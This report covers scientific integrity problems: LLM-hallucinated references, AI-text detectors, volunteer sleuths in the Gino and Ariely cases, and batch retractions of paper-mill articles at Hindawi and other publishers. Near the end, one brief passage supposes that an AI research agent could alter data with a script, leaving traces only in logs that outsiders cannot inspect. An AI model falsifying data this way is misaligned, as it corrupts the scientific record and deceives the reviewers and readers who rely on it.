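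Zhao and colleagues also found that a few careless authors were not responsible for most of the problem, because the growth came from papers in which a small share of the references had no match. People who wrote such papers tended to have published less than others in their field, and small teams had higher rates than large ones. Moderators at arXiv rejected a disproportionate number of manuscripts that contained hallucinated references, but an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references still got through. Among bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

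A paper can contain a fake reference even if its authors never used an LLM. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent work that papers dated 2019 and 2021 had already cited. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work once someone cites it, and later authors can copy that entry in good faith. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites elsewhere, 41.5% copied ready-formatted references without checking them. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries for non-existent publications have multiplied since 2024. Anyone who uses Google Scholar to confirm a reference may therefore be relying on an earlier author's mistake.

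### Will they disappear?

In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". There is a good case for this. Early studies collected in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* found that about half of ChatGPT's references were invented, and newer models do much better. Models with web access can retrieve a reference instead of composing it, and some now decline to answer when they aren't sure. Checking that a paper exists is also one of the easiest kinds of fact-checking.

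Published papers can't yet confirm that better AI tools are reducing hallucinated references. Papers that appeared in early 2026 were mostly submitted in 2025 and written with the models of that time, so the rate could keep rising for months after the tools improved. Web search also leaves many errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, though that test covered all kinds of claims as well as references.

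A lower rate of hallucinated citations also doesn't guarantee fewer of them. In an experiment on legal writing, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that about 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were hallucinated, compared with 1.23% of those from early GPT-4o models. But newer models cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a reader had more to verify.

Journals could catch fabricated references sooner by checking every reference list before peer review, as the *Lancet* letter recommends. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors when references look doubtful, and usually rejects manuscripts with more than a few such references. PLOS said it was exploring options for screening. If a real reference is flagged by mistake, authors can supply a link to the work. For published papers that contain fabricated references, Topaz would correct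 most and retract only those whose conclusions depend on the fabricated works.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

An author can also cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. A reference checker will pass the citation because the title, authors and DOI all match. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit" compared with AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Hosseini also criticised the *Lancet* letter for counting all references alike, when some matter much more to a paper's conclusions than others. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Hosseini and David Resnik argue that a hallucinated citation could amount to misconduct when citations serve as the paper's data,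 as in a review.

People misused references long before LLMs. Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP. Better search tools could make misuse worse while making hallucinated references rarer. A model that must support a sentence it has already written can now find a real paper on the topic and cite it, and the citation looks checked even if the paper doesn't support the sentence.

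Finding such citations takes much more work than looking up a title. The checker has to get the full text, which may be behind a paywall, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim, which specialists can disagree about. Zhao and colleagues say that reliable methods are still in development, and neither they nor the *Lancet* team measured how common such citations are. Zhao and colleagues also found that the real references in papers containing hallucinated ones lean towards more prominent authors, which suggests that LLMs influence the choice of references well beyond the invented ones.

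### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors analyze the prose instead of the references. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text to score new documents. Another method estimates the AI-written share of a large collection of documents from the frequency of certain words, since LLMs use some words more than people do.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts that people wrote alone and 6% of abstracts that an LLM helped to write. If it appears in 2% of this year's abstracts, then about 20% of them had help from an LLM. The estimate is useful for the whole collection, but the word is weak evidence about any one abstract, because four in ten of the abstracts that contain it would have been written without an LLM.

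Classifiers have the same problem. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open*, a detector flagged 11.2% of articles by March 2025. It had flagged up to 2.2% of articles a month before ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone could have written a paper with an LLM, so nearly all of those were false positives. It also flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors disclosed using an LLM.

The researchers know roughly how often the detector is wrong, so they can correct for its errors across a large group. If it wrongly flags 2.2% of papers by people who used no LLM, catches 40% of the rest, and flags 11.2% overall, then about 24% of the articles involved an LLM. The 40% may be too low, since many authors who disclosed LLM use may only have had an LLM tidy their sentences. If the detector catches 80% of the text that matters, the share is about 12%. The range is wide, but both estimates are well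 above what false positives could produce.

Nobody can correct a single paper's score in this way. Under the first set of assumptions, out of 1,000 articles, the detector would flag 95 that involved an LLM and 17 that didn't, and would miss 143 that did. As with mill screening, its flags would be less reliable at a journal where fewer authors use LLMs.

Correct flags have also become less useful. Topaz and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 show signs of LLM-assisted writing. That figure isn't comparable with the 11.2%, because it is later and probably covers much lighter use. But if it is even roughly right, treating a flag as proof of misconduct would implicate most authors, including many who write in a second language and have good reason to get help with their English. The detector can't distinguish them from someone who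 had an LLM invent the results section.

The flags still have some statistical value, since papers whose abstracts show stronger signs of LLM writing also have more hallucinated references. But Badalova and Mayr warn against using a text detector to look for hallucinated references, because it doesn't check whether the cited works exist. An editor who suspects unchecked AI output would do better to ask the authors for a copy of the cited paper. Honest authors can nearly always provide one, but they have no comparable way to prove they wrote their own sentences.

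## Volunteer investigators: how they work and what it costs them

Editors won't ask a paper's authors for anything unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that reason often comes from a sleuth. Some sleuths are scientists who check papers in their spare time, as Steven Zielske did with the SNHG1 paper. Others do it professionally, like Elisabeth Bik, who counted the duplicated Western blots and mentions income from consulting, speaking and donations in *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (2026). Many use pseudonyms.

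### How a case runs

A case usually begins when a sleuth notices something odd in a paper, such as a familiar-looking image or an impossible average. The sleuth documents it and posts it on PubPeer. PubPeer's *Frequently asked questions* limit comments to "facts, logic and publicly verifiable information", so a comment can point out that two blots are identical but shouldn't guess who copied one. Moderators enforce these rules without judging whether the science in a comment is right. The paper's authors get an alert and can reply. A sleuth with more evidence may write a blog post. The sleuth usually also writes to the journal and waits for a response.

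Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports PubPeer figures from November 2026, in which 20,784 papers had comments before their retraction, with a median of ten months between the first comment and the retraction. Journals have retracted 59,843 papers since PubPeer's launch in 2012, so about a third of retractions followed a comment. The share is higher for highly cited papers. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, examines 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 58% had a PubPeer comment before then, and ten commenters together posted the first comment on 27% of the 800.

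A comment posted before a retraction didn't necessarily cause it, since the publisher may already have been investigating. An older study by Paul Brookes found more corrections and retractions among papers that critics had discussed publicly than among papers they had raised only in private. But Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* (2014) notes that the papers raised in private were about three years older, and that Brookes did not release the list of papers for others to check.

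The ten-month median also leaves out every paper the journal never acted on. *How do journals deal with problematic articles* (2023) classified 17,244 papers with PubPeer comments and found that only 21.5% of those that deserved a notice from the journal had received one. After Bik reported the 782 papers in her survey, journals initially issued six retractions and 60 corrections, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Easy cases can stall too. In November 2025 Springer Nature flagged a paper that cited a non-existent article by a co-founder of Retraction Watch, and Retraction Watch reported a year later that the journal still hadn't updated it.

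Most of the harm may be done by the time a journal acts. Sleuths questioned a group of clinical trials that went on to collect more than 10,000 citations. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* reports that citations peaked roughly four to five years after publication and that the journals' notices had little effect on citations.

### Francesca Gino

The best-documented case concerns Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied ethics. Data Colada is a blog by three behavioural scientists, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons. In 2021 they and some anonymous researchers examined studies Gino had co-written and sent Harvard a report on four of them.

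One of the four appeared in a 2012 paper on dishonesty, in which 101 people solved maths puzzles for money, reported their own scores and filled in a payment form. Some signed an honesty pledge at the top of the form and others at the bottom. The paper reported that 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top.

*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2023) examines a study whose data were online. The spreadsheet was apparently sorted by group and then by participant number, but eight rows were duplicated or out of order. Those eight were among the most extreme in their groups, and all of them favoured the study's hypothesis.

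An Excel file also contains a hidden list, called calcChain, of the order in which the program calculates its formulas. If someone drags a row elsewhere, its formulas keep their old place in the list. Participant 7's row was now in the group that signed at the bottom, but in calcChain its formulas came between those of participants 3 and 10 of the control group, where the sorting would have put them. Most of the other displaced rows also seemed to have come from a different group. One had moved only within its own group, which did not change the results, and the bloggers could not fully explain it.

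The list can't show who moved the rows. The bloggers point out that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data for this study. Gino denies altering any data. Gino's *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper* disputes both the bloggers' choice of suspicious rows and their reading of calcChain.

Harvard could examine evidence that the Data Colada bloggers could not. For a 2020 study with 599 participants, a forensic firm compared the posted data with the original file in Gino's account at the survey company Qualtrics. Simmons (2024) reports in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* that the comparison confirmed the blog's deductions about how someone had altered the data. Harvard's investigators concluded in a 1,288-page report that Gino had committed misconduct. The dean, Srikant Datar, put Gino on leave for two years, took away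 the named professorship and arranged requests to retract the papers. Data Colada published its findings in June 2023, after Harvard had acted.

Gino sued Harvard, Datar and the three bloggers for $25 million that August. In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims. The judge ruled that Gino is a public figure, which in American law makes defamation much harder to prove (Ethier, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to protect opinions whose authors disclose the facts behind them (ACLU, *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, 2023). Sleuths disclose those facts when they publish their data and code along with their conclusions.

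The judge let a breach of contract claim go forward. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, the first time it had done so to any professor since formalising its modern tenure rules about eighty years earlier. Gino's lawyers argued that the university had broken its own procedures. They said it allowed her only two advisers, which ruled out hiring a data expert, and made her prove her innocence.

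Harvard sued back in August 2025, accusing Gino of defaming it with a falsified dataset. Gino had announced in October 2023 that she had found a file showing that Harvard had investigated the wrong data. A forensic expert hired by Harvard found this file in a 2024 copy of Gino's laptop but not in a 2021 copy. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) goes through the expert's report. Excel recorded the last save as 23 September 2023, while the computer's catalogue gave a date in July 2010. Copying or saving a file can't normally produce that combination, and the expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. The laptop's log showed the file arriving from a USB drive on the day of the last save. This account comes from Harvard's expert and Simonsohn, a blogger whom Gino had sued, and no court has ruled on it.

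On 2 November 2026 the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims, which cancelled a trial set for December. The judge found that Harvard had enough evidence at the time to act as it did, but did not decide whether Gino committed misconduct (Chavez 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim, arguing among other things that three of the four papers were too old for Harvard to investigate (Chavez and Devine Guzmán 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit*). The judge has entered no final judgment, and Harvard's counterclaim is still pending, more than five years after the sleuths went to Harvard.

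### Dan Ariely

Data Colada's next prominent case took six weeks. In 2002 Dan Ariely of Duke University and Klaus Wertenbroch of INSEAD published a study in *Psychological Science* reporting that people do better work under evenly spaced deadlines than under ones they set themselves. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026) describes what followed. Kyle Hyndman, then a graduate student, asked Ariely for the data in 2006 and received them. In 2023 Hyndman and Alberto Bisin began repeating one of the experiments and sent the original files to Data Colada. Their replication did not confirm the result.

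The replication came out on 15 July 2026. On 20 July the bloggers sent their analysis to the authors and the editor. The bloggers had found duplicated values, an effect implausibly large for 60 students, and measurements that should rise and fall together but didn't. Wertenbroch asked for a retraction on 23 July, and the journal retracted the paper on 2 September.

Ariely accepts that the data "cannot be trusted" but says he doesn't know how this happened. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely adds that neither the surviving records nor memory can settle it. Nobody has established who tampered with the data. (Ariely also co-wrote the 2012 paper on honesty pledges. He had supervised another of its experiments, whose data Data Colada showed in 2021 to be fabricated, and the bloggers say they don't know for sure by whom.)

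The retraction was quick partly because the journal only had to judge the findings, while most of the years in the Gino case were spent deciding what Harvard could do to her. It also took some luck. Simine Vazire, the editor, said that the failed replication alone would not have been grounds for an investigation, so the retraction depended on files that Hyndman had thought to request twenty years earlier. Ariely had refused to let Hyndman and Bisin publish their own analysis of those files.

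### Costs and support

The professors who run Data Colada have tenure at well-known universities, but they still needed donations for their legal defence, and a fundraising campaign collected more than $378,000. Gino also had backers, including the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who has helped pay her legal costs. A pseudonymous sleuth or a postdoc accusing a senior scientist could hardly count on similar donations, and may drop a case after one lawyer's letter.

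Anonymity is the easiest protection for sleuths, but it can depend on the journal keeping their names private. In 2026 a kidney journal published an email from a paper's authors that named the sleuth who had reported the paper. The publisher called this an "administrative error", according to Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026). Retraction Watch's *Authors respond with 'a bit like a threat' after journal reveals postdoc's identity* (2026) describes a similar exposure in physics. Sleuths also face insults, and one sleuth's list of them, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Scientific sleuthing*, includes "failed scientists, frauds, conflicted, malicious [or] defamatory".

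Volunteer investigators are rarely paid for their work, although they occasionally receive money under whistleblower law. The Center for Scientific Integrity, the parent organisation of Retraction Watch, now runs a Sleuths in Residence Program. Publishers can also employ people to do more of the work, and PLOS has enlarged its publication ethics team. Bishop thinks one employee could read all new PubPeer comments in about 40 minutes a day. That seems right, but resolving the comments takes far longer because someone has to obtain the data and hear from the authors.

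### The case against relying on sleuths

Sleuths appoint themselves. An ombudsman at a Max Planck Institute, quoted by Schneider (2026) in *How AI will end science fraud*, compared a pseudonymous critic to a journal referee whom no editor had chosen. The usual reply is that it doesn't matter who points out that two images are identical, since anyone can look. This reply works well for duplicated images but less well for disputes over method, where readers have to trust the critic's judgment.

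It is hard to say how often sleuths are wrong. Bishop read all 345 PubPeer comments on papers from British universities over two years and found that every one followed the site's rules, but a comment that follows the rules can still be wrong. The 58% figure comes from starting with retracted papers and looking back for comments, so it doesn't measure how many comments were made on sound papers. Bishop's better argument is that journals are very reluctant to retract papers and rarely do so without good evidence.

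Because so few people do so much of the work, their interests largely determine which papers get checked. Image specialists concentrate on biomedicine, and a sleuth who reads only English will miss most of what appears in other languages. Authors who share their data are also more exposed to scrutiny than those who don't. Data Colada could examine the signing study because its data were online.

A public accusation also does damage before anyone has ruled on it. Data Colada normally asks authors for a response before publishing. It gave Ariely six weeks' notice but skipped this step with Gino because it presumed Harvard had vetted the claims. A proven case hurts bystanders too. Wertenbroch, who requested a retraction, calls retraction "one of the worst things that can happen to a scientist" (*Wertenbroch Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139*, 2026).

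Accusers can have political aims. In December 2023 conservative activists publicised plagiarism complaints against Claudine Gay, then president of Harvard, who was already under attack for congressional testimony on antisemitism. Gay resigned within weeks. Some of the passages needed correcting, and an accuser's motive doesn't change whether a passage was copied. But motive affects whose work gets searched, and checking only opponents' work is unfair even when the findings are accurate.

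A documented report deserves attention despite these objections. The objections do support having journals do the checking themselves, since a journal can examine every paper it publishes and hear from the authors in private.

### Sleuthing with AI

PubPeer has collected about half a million comments in 14 years, or some 36,000 a year. At that rate, even if every comment were on a different new paper, only about one in 175 of the 6.3 million papers published in 2025 would have received one. AI is making papers easier to produce but is not increasing the number of sleuths.

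AI can help each sleuth work faster. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five by hand. Error checkers have also become much better since the 2025 tests in which the best model found a fifth of the serious errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that a model caught 99% of the errors in their benchmark's single-error test for the first time in July 2026.

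A checker that catches nearly every error can still make false accusations. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. The project had screened about 50,000 papers superficially and found little wrong with them. The 872 came from 659 papers that it examined closely, an average of more than one per paper. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few from papers Torrey knew. The first "error" was a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey had co-written a paper critical of that claim, but he thought it was perhaps generous and still backed by evidence. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's own mistakes, and that people spent their time correcting them.

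Castillo-Ramirez and the astrophysics project used broadly the same method, but he confirmed each flag before telling anyone. Confirming flags still takes an expert's time. Publishing unconfirmed flags shifts that work to the accused, who have to answer them in public.

AI may also make it easier to attack sleuths. In 2026 an author named Edward Mason, with no earlier publications on research integrity that Bik could find, posted 143 items on ResearchGate, many of them criticising PubPeer, Retraction Watch and Bik. Mason reasonably argues that sleuths should disclose conflicts of interest and have their findings independently verified, but he concedes that he has no evidence of any specific improper payment or concealed conflict. Bik complained to the preprint server SSRN and asked whether generative AI had been used. By late November SSRN had withdrawn all 36 of Mason's preprints there,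 without explaining what was wrong with them. Nobody has confirmed that AI wrote them, but 31 are dated within the same eleven days in August.

Even an expert with good AI tools sees only the published paper and whatever data the authors post. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that the researchers assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, and takes the result to show the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Data Colada could reconstruct the signing study because someone had edited a spreadsheet by hand, but an AI research agent that alters data with a script leaves no dragged rows. The evidence would be in the agent's logs, which a sleuth has no right to see, just as Data Colada had no right to open Gino's Qualtrics account.

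## Mass retraction: how the record gets corrected

A sleuth can report a problem, but the journal has to put the retraction notice on the paper. Editors developed the usual procedure for handling one paper at a time. Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, needed a different procedure when it found that paper mills had placed thousands of papers in its journals.

### Retracting one paper

Suppose a reader tells an editor that two blots in a published paper are identical. The editor looks at the figure and, if the complaint seems credible, asks the authors for an explanation and the original images. The authors might send originals that settle the matter, admit that they mixed up two files, or not answer.

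If an editor has credible grounds to suspect misconduct, COPE wants them to tell the authors' institution as early as possible. The journal may learn little in return, because US laws govern what a university can share about a misconduct investigation, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) points out.

Under COPE's September 2025 guidelines, editors should not delay a retraction because the authors haven't responded or because a university investigation is pending. An editor who expects the investigation to take several months should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. The editor may later clear, correct or retract the paper, or leave the expression of concern in place permanently if the evidence remains inconclusive.

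An editor needs clear evidence of at least one of COPE's grounds to retract a paper. According to Science Editor, these include unreliable findings, plagiarism, compromised peer review and authorship that the journal can't verify.

The editor then writes a notice. ICMJE recommends that it explain the reason for the retraction, appear in the journal's table of contents, and link to the paper, which should link back. The journal should also mark the abstract, the full text and the PDF as retracted, since many readers see only one of them. Notices often fall short of this. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some contain little more than the fact that the journal has retracted the paper.

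The publisher also has to update the paper's metadata, the machine-readable record that other services copy. Hindawi's *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (2023), a white paper by Wiley staff, recommends doing this through Crossref, a shared registry of publications, so that databases and other services can update their own records. Until they do, someone who finds the paper through one of them may not know it was retracted.

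COPE sets no deadline for any of these steps because cases vary so much. Andrew Grey, the Auckland sleuth, thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision and says it can currently take many months.

### What happened at Hindawi

Hindawi makes its money by charging authors to publish. After Wiley bought it in January 2021, its journals launched many special issues, collections of papers on one theme. An outside researcher, called a guest editor, usually proposes the theme, invites papers and decides which to accept.

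The white paper describes how a paper mill takes over a special issue. The mill either uses a researcher's stolen identity to pose as a guest editor or pays a real researcher to act as one, and it proposes a theme broad enough to fit almost anything. It then submits its own papers, uses the guest editor's account to send them to fake reviewers and accept them, and collects payment from the co-authors.

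In April 2022 the chief editor of a Hindawi journal raised concerns about papers in one special issue. Staff examined the rest of the journal and found suspicious reviewers who had worked on many of its papers. New software then let them check reviewer activity across all of Hindawi's journals. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that they found reviews with duplicated text, a few people who reviewed many papers, and reviews returned extremely quickly. In late September Wiley announced that it would retract 511 papers. The investigators had recommended the retractions based on reviewer activity alone.

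Sleuths dispute how much credit the publisher deserves. Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee (2023), noted that Wiley's announcement credited Hindawi's integrity team and mentioned neither the PubPeer comments nor a blog post by David Bimler, a retired psychologist who tracks such papers. James Heathers, who helped devise the GRIM test, argues in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that public reports showed obvious signs of mill activity before either company noticed it. Wiley's white paper thanks Bishop and other sleuths, and Hindawi drew on a list of PubPeer comments they had compiled. Although sleuths could recognise nonsensical papers, only the publisher could see who had reviewed them.

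Hindawi stopped publishing special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023. It then developed a method for judging thousands of papers. At least two people with doctorates, employed by outside contractors, assessed each paper, and a third person decided if necessary. They looked for six signs of manipulation:

- a topic that didn't fit the journal or special issue
- contradictions in the description of the research
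- a statement about data availability that didn't match the study
- inappropriate citations
- incoherent or irrelevant text
- compromised peer review

Software combined the answers into a score, and Hindawi retracted every paper that reached a threshold. The white paper gives neither the threshold nor an error rate.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals*, counted the notices in Hindawi's own files. Other totals differ mainly because they stop at different dates:

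| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 511 | Papers that Wiley said in September 2022 it would retract |
| 508 | Notices in the first wave, November 2022 to January 2023 |
| Over 8,000 | Retractions in 2023, up to mid-December |
| 11,371 | All batch retractions from November 2022 to March 2024 |
| More than 13,000 | Retractions from Hindawi journals reported by April 2025 |

The 11,371 papers came from 51 journals. Of these papers, 99.7% had appeared in special issues and three-quarters dated from 2022. In 967 papers the authors stated that they had used no data, although many of these papers contained original data.

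More than 2,100 of the retracted papers listed one of seven people as guest editor. One of the seven was a doctoral student whose identity had been stolen, and who denied ever answering Hindawi's emails about the special issues. A guest editor's name on a bad paper is therefore poor evidence of who accepted it.

The pause cost Hindawi $9 million in revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023). In December 2023, Wiley's interim chief executive put the lost revenue for the following fiscal year at $35–40 million, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). The total is at least $44 million, not including the cost of the investigation.

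Hindawi closed four of the worst-affected journals in May 2023. *Nineteen journals shut down by Wiley following delisting and paper mill problems* (King, 2024) reported in June 2024 that Wiley had closed 19 journals it acquired with Hindawi. Wiley called this normal business practice.

Wiley also dropped the Hindawi name and began checking guest editors' identity, experience and publishing history more strictly before approving a special issue. It sent letters to several hundred guest editors barring them from editing for or publishing in its journals. COPE and STM have since published guidance for all publishers on guest-edited collections, and STM's *New Resources on Best Practices for Guest-Edited Collections* stresses regular audits.

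### Why publishers retract in batches

In April 2023, a month before Hindawi's second and much larger wave of retractions, COPE issued advice on handling suspected mill papers together. *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) defines a batch as a set of articles whose shared features suggest that they came from the same mill. Handling the papers together lets an editor notice when an author's explanation for a strange sentence, which may sound reasonable on its own, matches the explanation from thirty other groups.

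The editor should still write to each group of authors separately and ask whether an outside company helped them, but COPE makes asking for raw data optional. Journals often can't tell real data files from invented ones without the institution's help, and the files give little evidence of whether someone manipulated the peer review. The editor can also act without hearing from the institution or finding a "smoking gun", because the decision depends on whether the editor still trusts the papers.

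Retracting a paper makes sense if a mill wrote its reviews, even if the results happen to be right. Peer review is a large part of what a journal offers its readers, and the journal has no basis for vouching for a paper that nobody independent checked. Such a retraction doesn't prove that the results are false.

Mass retraction is fast. Hindawi's second wave comprised 10,863 notices in 43 weeks, or about 250 a week. Gao and colleagues found that papers in the batches stayed up for an average of 526 days, compared with 797 in another study of retractions. That comparison overstates Hindawi's speed, since most of its retracted papers were recent and couldn't have been up for much longer. But editors who asked for the raw data behind all 11,371 papers would probably not have finished yet.

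Other publishers now do the same. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* reports that Sage retracted 1,561 papers from the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*. The MDPI blog post *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) lists compromised peer review and paper mills among the three main reasons for retraction across the industry in 2025.

Batch evidence should also hold up better against generative AI than image or wording checks. An LLM can draw a new blot for every paper, but the mill still needs reviewer accounts and a cooperative editor, and the publisher has records of both. Some batch evidence will get weaker, because an LLM can also write a different review for each paper. Similar wording, which COPE suggests as one way to link papers, has become risky evidence because honest authors who use the same LLM may sound alike.

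Batch retraction is of little use against people working separately. If 200 doctors each use an LLM to produce an NHANES paper and send it through ordinary peer review, the publisher will find no shared reviewer or guest editor linking the papers.

### The risk to honest authors

Some of the retracted papers may have been honest work. Hindawi's special issues invited submissions publicly, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, some authors may not have known that a mill was involved. Nobody outside Wiley can tell how often this happened. If it was true of only 2% of the 11,371 papers, about 230 were retracted because of someone else's fraud.

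Authors also find it hard to contest a batch notice. In its final notice, covering 678 papers, Sage lists five signs of manipulation and says it found "one or more" of them, without specifying which applied to which paper. One sign is that the paper cites other papers that journals have since retracted. Paper mills tend to cite their own products, so this is useful evidence about a large group of papers but weak evidence about one author, who can't know which papers a journal will retract later. The author with the most papers in that batch, 20, told Retraction Watch that Sage had acted "without any reason and evidence".

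Publishers have a reason to keep retraction notices vague, since a paper mill could use the details to avoid detection. COPE therefore advises against listing specific indicators. It also tells editors to avoid the term "paper mill" and not to imply that any individual is guilty unless an institution has reached that finding.

This caution makes mill papers harder to count. In *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, Cheng, Yang and Allen (2026) found 10,409 retracted mill papers up to 2024 in Retraction Watch's database, with a large spike in 2023. Hindawi alone had retracted more papers than that by March 2024, most for suspected systematic manipulation, so the count seems to miss many.

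Cheng and colleagues traced 87.8% of the papers they studied to China. Authors in mainland China also contributed to about 89% of the retracted Hindawi papers in Web of Science, and the two sets of papers probably overlap heavily. But the 50 most productive Chinese institutions were involved in only 18.6% of the retracted Hindawi papers from China, compared with 54.9% of all papers from China, so a Chinese address is a poor reason to suspect an author.

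COPE's 2025 guidelines offer some protection to authors who weren't involved in the manipulation, saying that journals should offer them a new review before publishing the notices. COPE introduced this about 18 months after the last of the 11,371 retractions. A new review suits authors whose only problem was a fake reviewer, but reviewers normally trust the data, so a good forgery could pass too. Editors should probably ask for the raw data at this stage, because they would have far fewer papers to check and the authors who accept the offer have good reason to cooperate.

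Batch retraction seems justified when the publisher's records connect each paper to a compromised reviewer or editor. It is harder to defend when the evidence is mainly irrelevant citations or clumsy text, which honest authors also produce.

### Five years at *Bioengineered*

Correction can be slow even when papers are handled as a group. In 2021, *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal, began investigating a spike in submissions and in requests to change the author list after submission, which could mean someone was selling author slots. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, put the journal on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025.

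In July 2025 Taylor & Francis stopped accepting submissions to *Bioengineered* to focus on the investigation. It also put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 articles after an analysis led by René Aquarius, who also led the study of images in brain haemorrhage research. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026.

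| Publisher or journal | First warning | Most recent stage | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindawi | April 2022 | 11,371 retractions by March 2024 | Just under 2 years |
| *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems* | About the end of 2023 | Last of 1,561 retractions, April 2025 | About 16 months |
| *Bioengineered* | 2021 | 119 retractions in October 2026, investigation still open | About 5 years |

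These are the dates on which publishers or indexers are known to have had concerns. Heathers would measure Hindawi's response time from an earlier date. Hindawi was probably faster than *Bioengineered* partly because it hired contractors and had reviewer records that connected the papers.

*Bioengineered* posted its "under investigation" notices about four years after it began investigating. Under COPE's current guidelines, editors should warn readers within months if a concern is credible.

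### Is deindexing the stronger sanction?

Web of Science dropped 19 Hindawi journals in March 2023, and Scopus dropped 13 over the year. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, also stops counting the citations that a delisted journal's papers make to other work, according to a George Washington University page. In July, Malaysia's higher education ministry barred researchers at public universities from publishing government-funded work in any Hindawi journal.

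Deindexing may have pushed two other publishers to act. Clarivate put the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems* on hold shortly after Sage acquired it, and Sage's investigation began soon afterwards. Taylor & Francis closed *Bioengineered* to submissions two months after Clarivate delisted it. The timing doesn't prove that Clarivate forced either decision, and Taylor & Francis had been investigating since 2021.

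When a journal is delisted, paper mills lose much less than honest authors, who can't move papers they have already published, because mills can switch to other journals. Wiley acknowledged in an April 2023 statement on its second round of retractions that "Fraud migrates".

Deindexing also made it harder to correct the record. Gao and colleagues found that Web of Science had indexed only 2,796 retraction notices for the 11,080 retracted Hindawi papers it listed, because it had already dropped some of the journals. A database that delists a journal should therefore keep collecting its retraction notices.

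Indexers may be becoming more willing to act against large journals. In October 2026, PubMed put *Scientific Reports* on hold while the US National Library of Medicine re-evaluates it. The journal had published an autism infographic containing the nonsense phrase "Medical frymbial".

### What a retraction leaves in place

Gao and colleagues counted about 26,600 citations to the retracted Hindawi papers in Web of Science by April 2024, excluding those they could identify as coming from retraction notices. The papers averaged 2.4 citations each, although 39% had none and one had 150. The count doesn't separate citations made before retraction from those made after. Retraction notices may do little to stop later citations, as happened with the clinical trials that sleuths questioned.

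Reviews are a larger worry. COPE's grounds for retraction cover a review that relies on retracted trials, but someone has to notice the problem and redo the analysis. The Problematic Paper Screener's Feet of Clay detector lists papers that cite retracted work, so editors know where to look, but it doesn't show whether a review's conclusion depends on the retracted trials.

Retraction adds a label to a paper, but it doesn't change an AI model that has already trained on the unlabeled version. Horizons warns that fraudulent papers could reach search results and AI training data. Three-quarters of the batch-retracted Hindawi papers appeared in 2022 and went unretracted for well over a year on average, so a developer who collected scientific text in early 2023 could easily have included thousands of them.

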